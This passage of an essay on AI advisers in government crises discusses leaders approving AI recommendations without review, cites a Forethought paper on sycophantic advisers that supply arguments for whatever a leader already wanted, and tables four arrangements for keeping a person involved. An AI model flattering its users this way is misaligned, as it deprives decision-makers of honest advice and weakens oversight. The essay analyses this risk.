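Kennedy's first reaction in October 1962 supports the doubts about intuition. But days of argument changed his mind, and a leader who reviews a machine's advice in ten seconds would have no time for that.

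### A signature without a decision

Without anyone planning it, leaders may keep formal authority over decisions but in practice approve whatever an AI adviser recommends. After a hundred good recommendations, a president might ask fewer questions. The staff who used to prepare independent assessments could then seem expensive, and a later government might cut them. If a recommendation then looked wrong, leaders would have nobody who could propose a worked-out alternative.

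The reverse can also happen. The Forethought paper warns of sycophantic advisers that tend to confirm what their users already believe. The leader then does make the decision, but the system supplies good arguments for whatever the leader already wanted. In both cases, an outsider would see a recommendation followed by a signature. A record of what the leader preferred before reading the advice, and of how often the leader changed or rejected advice, would help to tell the two cases apart.

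If AI becomes a much better adviser, the most likely outcome may well be that people approve its advice without really reviewing it. This satisfies the law, lets leaders remain in charge and takes almost no time. But it leaves out the argument about values, which is the best reason for having a person involved and also the slowest part of the decision. A government that wants to keep that argument would have to set aside time for it.

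### Four ways to keep a person involved

How much a person slows events depends on what they are required to do. The table describes a hypothetical crisis in which a government takes six actions in a row, machines do all the other work instantly, and a leader is available throughout. It leaves out the time forces need to move, and the durations are illustrative.

| Arrangement | What the person does | What limits the speed | Human time for six actions |
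|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Examines and decides every case | The length of each deliberation | 6 hours, at an hour each |
| A person approves a policy | Sets the conditions before the crisis | Nothing human, until an event falls outside the policy | None, if the policy covers all six |
| A person holds a veto | Can stop each action during a fixed waiting period | The length of the waiting period | 1 hour, at ten minutes each |
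| A person signs as a formality | Confirms each recommendation without examining it | The time it takes to get a signature | 1 minute, at ten seconds each |
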